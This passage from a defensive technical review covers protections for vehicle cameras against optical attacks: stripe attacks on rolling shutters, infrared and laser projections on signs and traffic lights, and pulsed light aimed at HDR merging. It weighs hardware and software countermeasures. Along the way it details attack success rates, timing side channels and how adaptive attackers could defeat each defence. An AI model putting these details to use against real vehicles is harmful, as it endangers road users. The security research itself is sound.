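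Shrinking the image has the opposite effect. Sayles and colleagues shrank their phone pictures until 12 sensor rows became one row of the classifier's input. At that scale, scattered lines from a lamp that is on half the time would merge into a fairly even tint, much as with a global shutter. A distant sign that fills only 60 rows would shrink far less, so the classifier would still receive a striped sign.

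Whether such a sign misleads a recogniser depends on the attacker's goal. The closest evidence for sign reading comes from a road test in which Guo and colleagues compared their designed patterns with coloured stripes projected at random on the stop sign. With the random stripes, the classifier misread almost no frames. Those stripes were probably wider than one row and had not been optimised, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better by tuning the colour and the share of time the lamp is on. Still, the result supports the view that sign attacks need a particular pattern.

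An attack that hides objects may not need to control where the bands fall. Köhler and colleagues made objects disappear without such control, and they write that their attack benefits from fine stripes. A random scan order turns every flicker into stripes one row high, the finest possible, so it could leave this attack as strong as before or even strengthen it. Nobody has tested this, and a carmaker should do so before adopting the defence.

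Randomising the scan order does nothing against blinding or projected patterns if the lamp or projector stays on, because every row receives the light no matter when that row is exposed.

### What Yan and colleagues demonstrated

Yan and colleagues proposed reading the sensor's rows in random order as a defence against their laser attack on traffic lights. They simulated this order but did not build a sensor that uses it. They published one pair of images, in which the coloured stripe across the picture turns into lines scattered over the whole frame. They concluded that random order makes the attack ineffective, but they reported no success rate with the defence in place, so their result cannot be compared with the rates they measured without it. The slides from their conference talk contain similar before-and-after images and no further numbers.

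Their other findings give some reason to expect the defence to work against this attack. To cover a signal 60 rows high at full strength, the laser would have to stay on for about 1.1 ms on the illustrative camera, which would affect about 87 rows. If the rows were read in random order, only about 5 of those 87 would fall on the signal. To colour most of the signal, the attacker would have to keep the laser on for most of the readout, which would tint most of the image. When Yan and colleagues widened their stripes, the detector's confidence that the object was a traffic light fell sharply. Tinting most of the image might therefore make the car miss the light rather than misread its colour, and a car with a good map can detect that a light is missing. However, they measured this with solid stripes, and scattered lines could affect the detector differently.

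### Jagged edges and other costs

In an ordinary scan, neighbouring rows start their exposures 15 µs apart, so a moving object barely shifts between them. Randomising the order raises the average gap to a third of the readout time, or 5.4 ms, and the object shifts by a different amount in every row, which makes its vertical edges jagged.

The table shows the estimated effect for the geometry of the camera that Guo and colleagues attacked, which has a 12 mm lens and 1,928 pixels across a sensor 5.78 mm wide. At 50 m, a sign 75 cm tall fills 60 rows of the camera's image. The last column gives the blur from a 4 ms exposure, for comparison with the exposure defence discussed below.

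| Scene | Average shift between neighbouring rows in random order | Blur in a 4 ms exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side, car at 100 km/h | 1 pixel | 0.7 pixels |
| The same sign at 20 m | 6 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Another car crossing 20 m ahead at 50 km/h | 15 pixels | 11 pixels |
| Distant scenery while the car turns at 20 degrees a second | 7 to 8 pixels | 6 pixels |

A distant sign on a straight road would look almost normal, but crossing traffic would have jagged edges, as would most of the picture while the car is turning at a junction. Recognition models are trained on images without this jaggedness, so they would probably recognise less, even without an attack, until someone retrained them. No published test has measured the loss. Software could in principle use the time at which each row was exposed to straighten the edges, but it would first have to estimate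 how everything in the scene was moving.

An engineer could limit the damage by shuffling rows only within small blocks, although this is untested. In blocks of 60 rows, the average gap between neighbouring rows in the same block falls to 0.3 ms, and the crossing car shifts by less than a pixel. But a flash would then mark 13 rows within one or two blocks, so an attacker could again concentrate the light on the sign, though not in a chosen pattern.

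The random order might help cameras see LED traffic lights, which flicker. An ordinary scan covers all the rows of a signal in about 1 ms, so a short exposure can catch them all while the LEDs are off. A random order spreads those rows over 16 ms. If the LEDs were on for half of a 10 ms cycle, about 40% to 60% of the signal's rows would record light in every frame. The signal would still be visible, though striped and dimmer.

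### Varying the first row or the start of the frame

Yan and colleagues also suggested scanning the rows in their normal order but starting each frame at a random row and returning to the top after reaching the bottom. They did not simulate this version. Edges would look normal except at one seam, where two neighbouring rows are captured about 16 ms apart and a moving object appears torn.

The attacker's bands keep their shape but move to a new vertical position in every frame. A single band 13 rows high would touch the 60-row sign from 72 of the 1,080 possible starting rows, or in 6.7% of frames. That is about 3 of the 45 frames in the 1.5-second window that Apollo uses for traffic lights. Yan and colleagues expected only occasional successes in separate frames, too few to change how the car drives. Random starts would also defeat the fallback they describe for an attacker who cannot time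 the laser, which is to let a stripe drift slowly through the image until it crosses the traffic light.

An attacker can respond by filling the whole frame with repeated bands, so that some always land on the sign. Guo and colleagues did this in the version of GhostStripe that cannot sense when a frame starts. They also optimised the pattern to work at any height. In their offline tests, it caused a wrong class at 87.2% of alignments when they had full knowledge of the classifier and 81.1% when they could only query it. Sayles and colleagues had optimised their light in the same way, and in simulation their classifier labelled a street sign "monitor" 99% of the time, averaged over all alignments. So moving the bands may not restore the correct reading in a given frame.

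Randomisation can still make the errors less consistent from frame to frame. The best evidence is a road test in which the GhostStripe team left the timing of the bands uncontrolled, and the correct class remained the most common output. The team also calculated the entropy of the outputs within 1.5-second windows, which is zero when every frame gives the same class and rises as the classes vary. Entropy averaged 2.55 without timing control, while no run of the targeted attack averaged more than 1.28. The bands in that test drifted rather than jumping as they would with random timing, but they passed through a similar range of positions. Software could use the variation as a warning of a fault.

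Changing when the frame starts moves the bands in a similar way without altering the scan. Ordinary clock errors also move the bands, but too slowly to have the same effect. Köhler and colleagues give the example of a camera that runs at 30.0025 frames a second instead of 30. On the illustrative camera, bands timed for exactly 30 frames a second would drift by 0.2 rows per frame and take about 11 seconds to cross the sign.

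Deliberate variation could be much larger with little drawback. The targeted version of GhostStripe tolerates misalignments of up to about 10% of the sign's height, which here means 6 rows or 0.09 ms. Shifting each frame's start at random by up to 0.9 ms would spread the bands over the full height of the sign. The camera has almost 17 ms to spare between frames, and a car at 100 km/h moves only 2.5 cm in 0.9 ms.

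In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of random shift, called capture-timing dither, as a defence against FLASH, their pulsed-light attack on temporal HDR. They suggest varying the start of the whole frame or of the separate exposures within it, so that regular pulses do not keep hitting the same exposures. They did not test this defence, but one of their control experiments gives it some support. Regular pulses triggered a home security camera's low-visibility response in 10 out of 10 trials, while flashing at random frequencies never did. However, they randomised the lamp rather than the camera, and a vehicle camera might react differently.

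Domeke and colleagues warn that dither could disturb systems that expect regular capture times. A car that combines camera images with lidar or radar data needs the time of each measurement. An accurate time stamp on every frame would help, but not with equipment that triggers several sensors together at fixed intervals. Two cameras that measure depth by comparing their images would have to share the same random shifts and, if the scan order were random, the same row order. Otherwise, they would record a moving object at different moments and measure its distance incorrectly.

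### Using exposure time as a defence

Long exposures smooth the bands, and this began to matter at roughly the same exposure time in both sets of experiments. In exposure tests by Sayles and colleagues, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time at 1/750 s or shorter. Guo and colleagues tested the targeted version of GhostStripe on a one-tenth-scale model road. At 1/750 s or shorter, it worked well across the distances they tried. At 1/500 s it worked well only when the sign was closer than the equivalent of 17.5 m, and at 1/250 s it failed. Long exposures protect least at close range, where the classifier still often misread the sign and a later reading may replace an earlier, correct one.

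The drawback is motion blur. At 100 km/h a car travels 11 cm in 4 ms. Guo and colleagues base their 1/500 s limit for moving cameras on a photography website's guide to shutter speeds rather than on tests with vehicles. The table above suggests that the amount of blur depends on the scene. A 4 ms exposure would blur a distant sign on a straight road by less than a pixel, but a crossing car by about 11 pixels.

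A 4 ms exposure also collects 20 times as much light as the illustrative camera's 0.2 ms, so in daylight the camera would need a darker filter or a smaller aperture to avoid saturation. It would then record less light at night, unless it could remove the filter or reopen the aperture. A long exposure might suit a camera that only reads distant signs, but not one that also has to detect pedestrians and crossing cars.

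Varying the exposure at random within the short range would probably achieve little. Guo and colleagues prepared attacks for four exposures between 1/750 and 1/2000 s and tested each on a camera set to a different exposure. The attacks still worked over a wide range as long as the actual exposure stayed below 1/500 s. Köhler and colleagues calculated how wrongly guessing the exposure changes the width of the bands. With the shortest pulses, the bands on one camera could be up to 11 times as wide as intended. An attacker who only wants to hide objects can use the longest pulses, which generally hid more objects and made the width off by at most a factor of 3, an acceptable error for that purpose.

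An attacker can also estimate the automatic exposure. Köhler and colleagues did this for a surveillance camera, using a light-meter reading and the sensitivity given in the camera's datasheet. When they set the exposure manually to their estimate, the colour distributions of the images correlated at more than 0.99 with those of images taken with automatic exposure. Randomly varying the exposure would make such estimates less accurate, but the camera would have to adjust its gain to keep the brightness steady, and the shorter exposures would be noisier.

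### When the attacker can learn the timing

All the random schemes depend on the attacker not knowing the camera's choices in advance. A random scan order that the attacker can predict would be worse than an ordinary scan. With an ordinary scan, the attacker can fit only about five separate bands on the 60-row sign. In a shuffled scan, the sign's rows occupy slots that are on average 18 apart, and a flash marks only 13 slots. An attacker who knew the order could give more than 30 of the sign's rows their own colour, drawing a much finer pattern than an ordinary scan allows.

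The camera therefore needs a random number generator whose output nobody can predict from earlier values, with a different secret starting value in every unit. Suppose a manufacturer used a simple 16-bit generator that begins at the same value whenever the car starts. It could produce at most 65,536 different orders, and at 30 frames a second it would repeat after 36 minutes. An attacker could record the whole sequence from a camera of the same model, and would then only need to work out how long the target car had been running.

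Some timing information also leaks from the hardware. Guo and colleagues clamped a current sensor around the power wire of each of four cameras, including the one specified for Apollo, and found spikes that recurred at the camera's frame rate. They learned the delay between the spike and the first row on one Apollo camera and used it to place light on another of the same model. The largest error was 6 rows out of 1,088, compared with 3 rows on a different model.

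Because GhostStripe restarts its light pattern at each spike, it would stay in sync with a camera that randomly varies when each frame starts. The variation would still hamper an attacker who has to rely on the published frame rate. That case is more likely, because fitting the sensor requires access to the car. Guo and colleagues name remote sensing of the camera's timing as future work. A carmaker could try to hide the spikes by filtering the power supply or shielding the cable, but Guo and colleagues did not test either.

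If the first row or the scan order is random, an attacker can't work it out just from knowing when the frame starts. Nobody has reported recovering the row order from a camera's power wire, but there has been little reason to try while cameras scan from top to bottom. An attacker who managed it would also have to act fast, because each row on the illustrative camera is exposed for only 0.2 ms.

Köhler and colleagues point out that an attacker with access to the camera's feed could adjust the light step by step until the bands appear where the attacker wants them. This could reveal a fixed scan order, but it would not work against one that changes with every frame. A carmaker should therefore protect live video from the driving cameras and the list of slots sent with each frame.

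### Whether a carmaker can buy it

Neither Yan and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues names an automotive sensor with a random scan order. Guo and colleagues expect random scanning to bring new requirements and extra costs for camera makers and carmakers, and think it may not be feasible for every vehicle. A carmaker should assume it would need a custom chip unless a supplier can show otherwise. A random starting row would probably also require changes inside the sensor.

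Frame dither is easier to add. According to Domeke and colleagues, it needs support in the camera's driver or firmware, so it could reach some existing cameras as an update. Lack of evidence may hold back all of these schemes more than hardware does. In their 2024 review, Kühr and colleagues found no research devoted purely to defences in the sensor, only countermeasures proposed in papers mainly about attacks.

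## Protecting the rest of the camera: infrared filters and multi-exposure images

Neither a global shutter nor a random row order protects against a lamp that shines steadily on a road sign. If the lamp emits near-infrared light, which people cannot see, a filter in front of the sensor can block it. Cameras that merge several exposures into one image have a separate weakness to pulsed light. A carmaker can have the camera check the exposures before merging them, or choose a sensor that captures the whole brightness range at once.

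### Why some vehicle cameras record infrared light

People see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nm (millionths of a millimetre). Silicon image sensors also respond to near-infrared light, up to about 1,000 nm, and the colour filters over their pixels let some of it through. An infrared lamp therefore raises the readings of red, green and blue pixels together. Its light looks white, red, purple or magenta in the image, depending on the sensor.

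An infrared-cut filter sits between the lens and the sensor and stops most of this light. If τ is the share of infrared that the filter lets through, then for a steady lamp:

recorded pixel = visible light + τ × (infrared from the scene + infrared from the attacker)

Without a filter, the fraction of infrared light that gets through, τ, is 1. If a filter lets through only 1%, the attacker needs 100 times as much infrared light for the same effect. But the filter also blocks 99% of the scene's own infrared light, and that light helps the camera at night.

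Some carmakers leave the filter out for this reason. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues give the front cameras of the Tesla Model 3 as an example in *WIP*, a 2023 workshop paper. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) add in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* that filters cost money and can make lane markings harder to detect. They list Mobileye and Mercedes among the companies whose sensing systems remain sensitive to infrared.

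How much light a camera loses to an infrared filter at night depends on the lighting. If infrared supplied a third of the camera's signal, the camera with a filter would need to expose 1.5 times as long for the same brightness, or raise its gain, which would make the image noisier. Halogen headlights emit plenty of near-infrared and white LED headlights emit very little, so a camera on a car with LED headlights would probably lose less light, unless the car also has an infrared lamp.

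### Infrared attacks on road signs

The simplest of these attacks shines an invisible laser spot on a sign. Sato and colleagues used simulations to find the most damaging position for the spot, then tested it on real signs. Small classifiers misread a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign in all 40 images of each. When the team placed the spot at random, the classifiers misread the stop sign 6.75% of the time and the speed-limit sign 34% of the time. The 40 images came from only four indoor scenes, with the camera directly in front of the sign in dim light, so they don't show how often the attack would work on a road. The experiments varied the background and the position of the spot but did not compare cameras with and without a filter.

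The same team presented a fuller study, *Invisible Reflections*, at the NDSS security symposium in 2024. According to Zimmer and colleagues, laser spots like these can make a classifier give a wrong answer, but an attacker cannot choose which one. A later infrared study, citing the NDSS paper, says that a filter may interfere with seeing in low light.

Zimmer and colleagues gained that control by projecting a pattern of infrared light and shade onto the sign. An algorithm adjusts the pattern by repeatedly querying a classifier, and the result often works on other classifiers. The team tested four attacks that made a classifier misread the sign and one that hid the sign from a detector. At about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of an overcast day, the attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of stationary outdoor tests, which used ten patterns for each attack. When a car drove past at 10 or 30 km/h, they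 succeeded in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames. The classifier misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 96.3% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h.

Strong daylight weakens the attack. In the team's simulations of changing speed limits to the lowest one, the success rate fell from 92.48% at 2,000 lux to 41.05% at 4,000 lux, and direct sunlight is many times brighter than that. Headlights do little to weaken the attack, because international rules limit how much light they may cast at the height of a sign. Zimmer and colleagues assumed a camera without an infrared filter in their attack tests, then looked for software defences because filters impair vision in low light.

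In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the attack that can be switched on and off. They mounted infrared LEDs on spinning blades in front of a sign, so that the camera recorded a bright disc or a pair of wedges. When the LEDs are off, the blades are nearly invisible and the classifiers almost always read the sign correctly. An attacker could therefore leave the LEDs off until a particular car approached.

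The camera's exposure has to last at least one turn of the blades to capture the full pattern. At the 0.2 ms daylight exposure of the example camera from the earlier sections, the blades would have to turn 5,000 times a second, so the attack works only at dusk, at night and in dim indoor spaces such as car parks.

Kühr and colleagues tested 12 recognition models at distances of 5 to 20 m. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on German signs misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. Most of the others read it correctly at 5 m but failed at longer range, so a car might recognise the sign too late to react comfortably. Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015, was the most robust, failing in only one of eight combinations of pattern and distance. In five runs with a car moving at up to 10 km/h, seven models misread a speed limit in 23% to 98% of frames.

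### What a filter stops and what it leaves open

Kühr and colleagues also tested the same type of image sensor with and without an infrared filter. Two classifiers misread the sign in every image taken without the filter. The filter removed the infrared pattern, and both classifiers then read the sign correctly in every image, with an average confidence of about 93%.

Because the sensor was the same, the difference must come from the filter. The defence does not depend on the recognition model, so it does not need updating when the software changes. However, the test used low-power LEDs and a small embedded camera, not a vehicle camera. Kühr and colleagues expect the filter to stop other infrared attacks, but they tested it only against their own. Some light from a powerful laser could still pass through it.

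Filters also start to block at different wavelengths. One that starts at 850 nm would let through the infrared just beyond visible light, so a carmaker should ask for a cutoff close to the end of the visible range and for the value of τ at wavelengths up to 1,000 nm.

Kühr and colleagues warn that the filter can reduce image quality or reliability in low light, though they give no figure, and that fitting it to cars already on the road may be infeasible. A carmaker could use a filter that moves aside at night, but this is untested for this purpose and would expose the camera when infrared attacks work best. Newer sensors that imitate a filter's accurate colours by day and stay sensitive to infrared at night have the same weakness. A separate, filtered camera for reading signs would avoid this trade-off but add cost.

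An infrared filter does not stop attacks that use visible light. When Kühr and colleagues replaced the infrared LEDs with coloured ones, blue, cyan and magenta discs made the classifier misread a stop sign in every frame at every distance. Red, green and yellow discs worked much less reliably. People can see these discs, so the attack is less concealed.

Traffic lights have the same gap. Older signals use a bulb with a mirror behind it, and Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues, in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, a workshop paper from 2024, shone lasers into them. The mirror scatters the laser light and makes an unlit lamp look lit. The team compared infrared with visible lasers on three recognisers, in a dim laboratory:

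| Recogniser | Red light under infrared laser | Red light under visible green laser |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Read as green | Read as green |
| A model trained on the US dataset LISA | Read as green | Still read as red |
| Autoware | Still read as red | Read as a red right-turn signal |

The results in the table are for a laser aimed at the signal's green lamp. Although these tests compared lasers, not cameras with and without a filter, they suggest that a filter would have protected the LISA model from the dangerous error, while Apollo would still have reported green under the visible laser. In a further test with a camera moving at 2.6 km/h, the attack turned red into green 86% of the time and green into red 100% of the time. The attack relies on the mirror, and the team tested it only on incandescent signals, which cities are gradually replacing with LED ones.

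### How merging exposures creates a separate weakness

Temporal HDR merges exposures of different lengths, taken one after another. Domeke and colleagues cite a sensor design with exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 ms. The longest is 62.5 times the shortest, which extends the dynamic range by about 36 dB.

A common way to merge them is to divide each reading by its exposure time and take a weighted average:

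estimated brightness = Σ wⱼ × (Iⱼ ÷ Tⱼ) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here Iⱼ is the pixel's reading in exposure j, Tⱼ is the length of that exposure, and wⱼ is the reading's weight. The camera gives little or no weight to readings near zero or the pixel's maximum. The method assumes that the scene's brightness stays the same across all the exposures.

Suppose a pixel collects 10 units of light per millisecond. The three exposures record 8, 62.5 and 500 units, and each gives an estimate of 10 units per millisecond. If a pulse of attack light adds 400 units during the long exposure only, that exposure records 900 units and its estimate rises to 18. With equal weights, the merged value rises to 12.7. If this happens across the picture, the camera may treat the whole scene as brighter than it is and darken the finished image to compensate.

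A stronger pulse can fill the pixel during the long exposure. The camera then discards that reading and relies on the other two. This works in bright areas, but not in dark ones. A dark area that supplies 0.1 units per millisecond gives 5 units in the long exposure but only 0.6 in the medium one and 0.08 in the short one, so the two remaining readings are mostly noise.

Domeke and colleagues' FLASH attack exploits both effects with regular pulses of light. A long exposure has more time to catch a pulse than a short one, so the exposures receive unequal amounts of light even if the attacker does not know exactly when each one starts.

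FLASH needs the attack light to differ between exposures, whereas a stripe attack needs it to differ between rows within one exposure. A global-shutter camera that takes several exposures in sequence could therefore still be vulnerable to FLASH, while a rolling-shutter camera that takes only one would not have this weakness. Randomising the row order would not fix it, because a long exposure would still catch more pulses than a short one.

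### What pulsed light did to eight cameras

Domeke and colleagues tested FLASH on seven cameras indoors and on one driver-assistance device outdoors. To separate the effects of timing and brightness, they also shone a steady light of matching strength at the indoor cameras and flashed the lamp at random frequencies. The table shows how the images changed under FLASH.

| Camera | Median brightness compared with steady light | Frames at least 50% darker than under steady light | Frames at least 50% darker than under random flashing |
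|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | 25.1% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0% | 19.7% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | −41.5% | 27.0% | 30.3% |

The Wyze security camera gives the clearest evidence that timing is responsible. Its images had a median brightness of 11.2 units with no lamp, 68.2 with a steady lamp and 81.5 with a randomly flashing one, but only 9.0 under FLASH, slightly darker than with no lamp.

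The camera in the last row of the table took single exposures, yet many of its frames also became much darker. Pulsed light can evidently disturb other automatic adjustments too, so not all the darkening in the table is due to HDR. However, only 1.0% of that camera's frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, compared with 50.0% for the iPhone and 33.7% for the Wyze camera.

The driver-assistance test used a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the open-source software OpenPilot. The car was parked and the lamp stood 3 m directly in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, the area showing a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than in the matching recording without FLASH. The cone's contrast with its background fell by up to 90.8%. In most frames, though, the cone area became brighter. Glare was the main problem for the areas showing a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian, which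 never darkened by 50% or more.

Some frames also contained a dark horizontal band. Row timing may have contributed, since the lamp was flickering, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

OpenPilot normally displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red one when an object was in the way, but under FLASH it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues could not observe the software's internal state, so the missing path does not show that OpenPilot failed to detect the object or that a moving car would have behaved dangerously.

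Distance and surrounding light both weaken the attack. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 units with the lamp at 2 m to 12.6 at 8 m. In a separate test, it fell from 60.4 units in darkness to 6.1 at 27 lux, about the level of a well-lit street, where the lamp darkened the image instead of brightening it. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m, and extreme darkening occurred only at night. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 m in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp would affect its camera only briefly unless the car was slow or stationary.

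### Rejecting the inconsistent exposure

If the exposures disagree because a pulse reached only one of them, the camera can remove that one before merging. Domeke and colleagues built a prototype that does this for sets of three exposures:

1. It calculates a brightness measure for the short, medium and long exposures separately.
2. It compares each value with a reference, taken from clean or recent images with the same exposure.
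3. If one exposure deviates too far from its reference, the software marks it as corrupted.
4. It leaves that exposure out, or gives it a weight close to zero, and merges the other two.

In the example above, the long exposure records 900 units instead of the expected 500. If the software rejects that reading, it can recover the correct estimate of 10 from the other two. The car still gets an up-to-date image, which it would not if the software discarded the whole frame.

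The team tested the prototype on 756 simulated night images in which they had corrupted the long exposure. It caught every corrupted exposure and rejected no clean ones. The defence reduced the median error in the finished image's brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%. Some error is expected because the merged image no longer contains the long exposure.

The result supports the principle, but the test was easy. The software only had to recognise one kind of corruption, always in the long exposure, and the images came from a simulated room without traffic. On a road, oncoming headlights or a tunnel exit can also change the light between exposures, and Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that sudden harmless changes could look like an attack. Even a false rejection rate of 0.4% would remove a good exposure about every eight seconds at 30 frames a second.

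An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, could defeat the prototype by corrupting two exposures, because it removes at most one. The attacker could also keep the added light just below the threshold. If the reference comes from recent frames, gradually strengthening the pulses might shift the reference too. Nobody has tested the defence against these attacks.

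If an attacker corrupts the long exposure in every frame at night, the camera has to work without it for as long as the attack lasts. Rejecting that exposure stops it from ruining the whole image, but the shadows may still be too noisy to show a pedestrian. The camera therefore needs to report how often it rejects an exposure, so that the vehicle does not treat a degraded image as a normal one.

The prototype added a median of 109 ms per image. That is longer than three frames at 30 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 m in that time. The prototype was unoptimised Python code, and a version built into the image signal processor should be much faster. Getting access to the separate images may be a bigger obstacle, because commercial cameras usually do not expose them and some sensors do part of the HDR processing on the chip. In those cases, a carmaker would need the sensor or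 camera supplier to add the check.

Besides random shifts in capture timing, Domeke and colleagues suggest giving the camera its own spotlight or infrared lamp, which could light the scene so that the attacker's pulses have less effect. They did not test this. A carmaker could not combine an infrared lamp with an infrared-cut filter in one camera, because the filter would block the lamp's light.

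### Capturing the brightness range at once

Some sensors avoid the weakness by measuring bright and dark areas at the same time. In a split-diode pixel, a sensitive photodiode records shadows while a much less sensitive one records highlights without filling up. Other designs divide the pixel into sub-pixels or sort the charge from one photodiode into several stores during the exposure.

If both photodiodes collect light over the same period, a pulse reaches both:

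sensitive reading = a × (scene light + attack light)

less sensitive reading = b × (scene light + attack light)

The constants a and b are the two sensitivities. When the camera divides each reading by its constant, both give the same brightness as long as neither photodiode is full. The attacker can still add light and cause glare, but cannot make the readings contradict each other. Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to transfer directly to such sensors, though they did not test one.

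This protection depends on the two photodiodes having the same exposure time, but designers may want different times because LED lamps flicker. If a lamp is on for half of every 10 ms cycle, a 0.8 ms exposure has a 42% chance of missing its light completely. Any exposure longer than 5 ms captures some of the light, and an exposure of exactly 10 ms always captures the same amount.

LED flicker mitigation often relies on long exposures, which in a temporal HDR camera are also the most likely to capture an attacker's pulses. A camera that rejected its long exposure could lose its best view of an LED traffic light and be left with short exposures in which the light appears to be off. Ordinary flicker can also make the exposures differ without an attack, so a carmaker would have to account for real LED signals when setting the rejection threshold.

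A split-diode sensor can use its less sensitive photodiode for the long exposure, which lets it record LED lamps in daylight without saturating. But if that photodiode collects light for 11 ms and the sensitive one for only 1 ms, only the less sensitive one records a pulse during the other 10 ms. The readings are then inconsistent, much as they are in temporal HDR. Exposing both photodiodes for 11 ms would avoid this, but the sensitive one would saturate more easily in daylight, and moving objects would blur.

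Some available sensors combine a wide dynamic range with LED flicker mitigation. Domeke and colleagues cite a 2018 sub-pixel design that reaches 121 dB and OMNIVISION's OX08B40, an 8.3-megapixel automotive sensor that reaches 140 dB. A carmaker should ask for the start and end time of every exposure that goes into the final image, because the dynamic range figure does not show whether the sensor takes them all at the same time. It should also test the sensor with both pulsed light and ordinary LED flicker.

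## Detecting and repairing attacked frames in software

A carmaker can't easily replace the image sensors in cars it has already sold, but it can often update their software. A program that examines each frame could warn of an attack and, in some cases, repair the image. Comparing each frame with the previous one catches blinding but misses most stripe attacks, so researchers have built detectors that look for the stripes.

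### A stripe detector inside the object detector

An object detector begins with a stack of filter layers. The early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and the later ones combine these into larger shapes. Köhler and colleagues reasoned that the early layers would already respond to stripes, so a stripe detector could reuse those layers' output instead of processing the image from scratch.

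They attached a small branch to the object detector's first layer. The branch has one more layer of 32 filters, a step that keeps only each filter's strongest response anywhere in the image, and a final layer that uses those 32 numbers to classify the image as "attacked" or "clean". They trained only the branch and left the rest of the detector unchanged, so the branch does not affect which objects the car detects.

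For training and testing, they laid about 6,500 recorded stripe patterns over frames from 180 driving videos. They set aside a fifth of the patterns and a fifth of the frames for testing. The table shows their 2021 results for two object detectors, each with two sets of filter layers, over 3,560 test frames.

| Object detector | Filter layers | Accuracy | Attacked frames missed | Clean frames flagged | Change in running time |
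|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | MobileNet v2 | 98.8% | 32 | 10 | +0.57% |
| SSD | Inception v2 | 99.5% | 18 | 0 | +0.13% |
| Faster R-CNN | Inception v2 | 99.6% | 7 | 9 | −0.11% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 25 | 11 | +1.38% |

The branch adds practically no delay, at least on the powerful graphics card used for the test, where it changed the running time by less than the variation between measurements. Köhler and colleagues suggest that carmakers could deliver it as a software patch. The supplier of the recognition software would have to build it in, because the branch needs access to the object detector's internal layers.

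The test images closely resembled the training images. All the patterns came from one surveillance camera and one laser. The team used every tenth frame of each video, so if frames from the same video ended up in both the training and test sets, some would have looked nearly identical. Another camera could produce different-looking stripes. Kühr and colleagues note that processing in the sensor and image signal processor varies between manufacturers and can include noise reduction and lossy compression, both of which could alter a stripe's edges.

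Köhler and colleagues did not test the branch with a second camera, with footage of a real attack, with stripes confined to a road sign or against an adaptive attacker. The branch could in principle detect stripes on a small sign, because it keeps the strongest response from anywhere in the image. An adaptive attacker with a copy of the software could vary the width and brightness of the stripes to search for a pattern that still hides objects but no longer triggers the alarm.

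### How many false alarms a driver would get

A detector with 99.6% accuracy can still raise hundreds of false alarms an hour, because a camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in that time. Faster R-CNN with Inception v2 raised 9 false alarms in a test of 3,560 frames, but Köhler and colleagues do not state how many of those frames were clean. If half were, the false alarm rate was 0.5% (9 ÷ 1,780), or about 550 an hour. If nearly all were, it was 0.25%, or about 270 an hour.

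The version with no false alarms in the test might still produce many on the road. If something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Zero in 1,780 is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.17%, or about 180 false alarms an hour. A carmaker would need about 300 hours of clean video with no false alarms to show, with the same confidence, that they occur less than once in 100 hours of driving.

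Most cars will probably never be attacked, so nearly every alarm would be false. A detector that interrupted the driver hundreds of times an hour would be useless, even if it caught every attack.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

The car could respond only when several consecutive frames trigger an alarm. If each frame had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur about once every 70 hours. Waiting for three frames would take only 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m.

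But consecutive frames are not independent. If a slatted fence or a flickering street lamp triggers a false alarm in one frame, it will probably still be in view in the next. If each false alarm had a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame, false alarms would come in runs averaging 10 frames. At the same overall rate of 0.5%, there would be about 55 runs an hour, and 81% would last at least three frames. The driver would get about 44 false warnings an hour instead of one every 70 hours.

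Requiring 45 alarms in a row would reduce this to about one false warning every two hours, but 45 frames take 1.5 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 42 m in that time. The 90% figure is an assumption, so a carmaker would have to measure how long false alarms last in its own footage.

How long the car can safely wait depends on what the attack does. Tracking software keeps an object in memory for a set number of frames after the detector loses it, so hiding the object for a shorter time has little effect. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) therefore counts a disturbance as an attack only if it outlasts this period. The paper tested its detection method on driving video with digitally calculated perturbations, random noise and brightness changes, not with stripes or projected light.

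An attack that adds a false object can work faster. When Ben Nassi and colleagues tested a Tesla Model X, the car recognised every projected road sign that lasted longer than 416 ms. That is about 12 frames at 30 frames a second, so an alarm that needed 45 frames would come too late.

An adaptive attacker could also exploit a rule that requires consecutive alarms. An attacker who lit the sign in only two of every three frames would never cause three alarms in a row, but could still make the car misread the sign in most frames. A rule that required, say, 8 alarms in the last 15 frames would detect this, though nobody has tested it against such an attack.

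### GhostBuster: finding the stripes on a sign and removing them

In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed GhostBuster, a software defence against their own GhostStripe attack. GhostBuster checks for stripes inside the sign detector's bounding box and tries to remove any it finds before that part of the image goes to the classifier.

GhostBuster only works if the detector still finds the sign. In the road tests it did, and the boxes it drew during the attack overlapped almost completely with those it drew without the attack. In simulation, however, a modified attack made a different detector, YOLOv5s, miss the sign in some frames, mainly at short range and with short exposures. GhostBuster would have nothing to examine in those frames.

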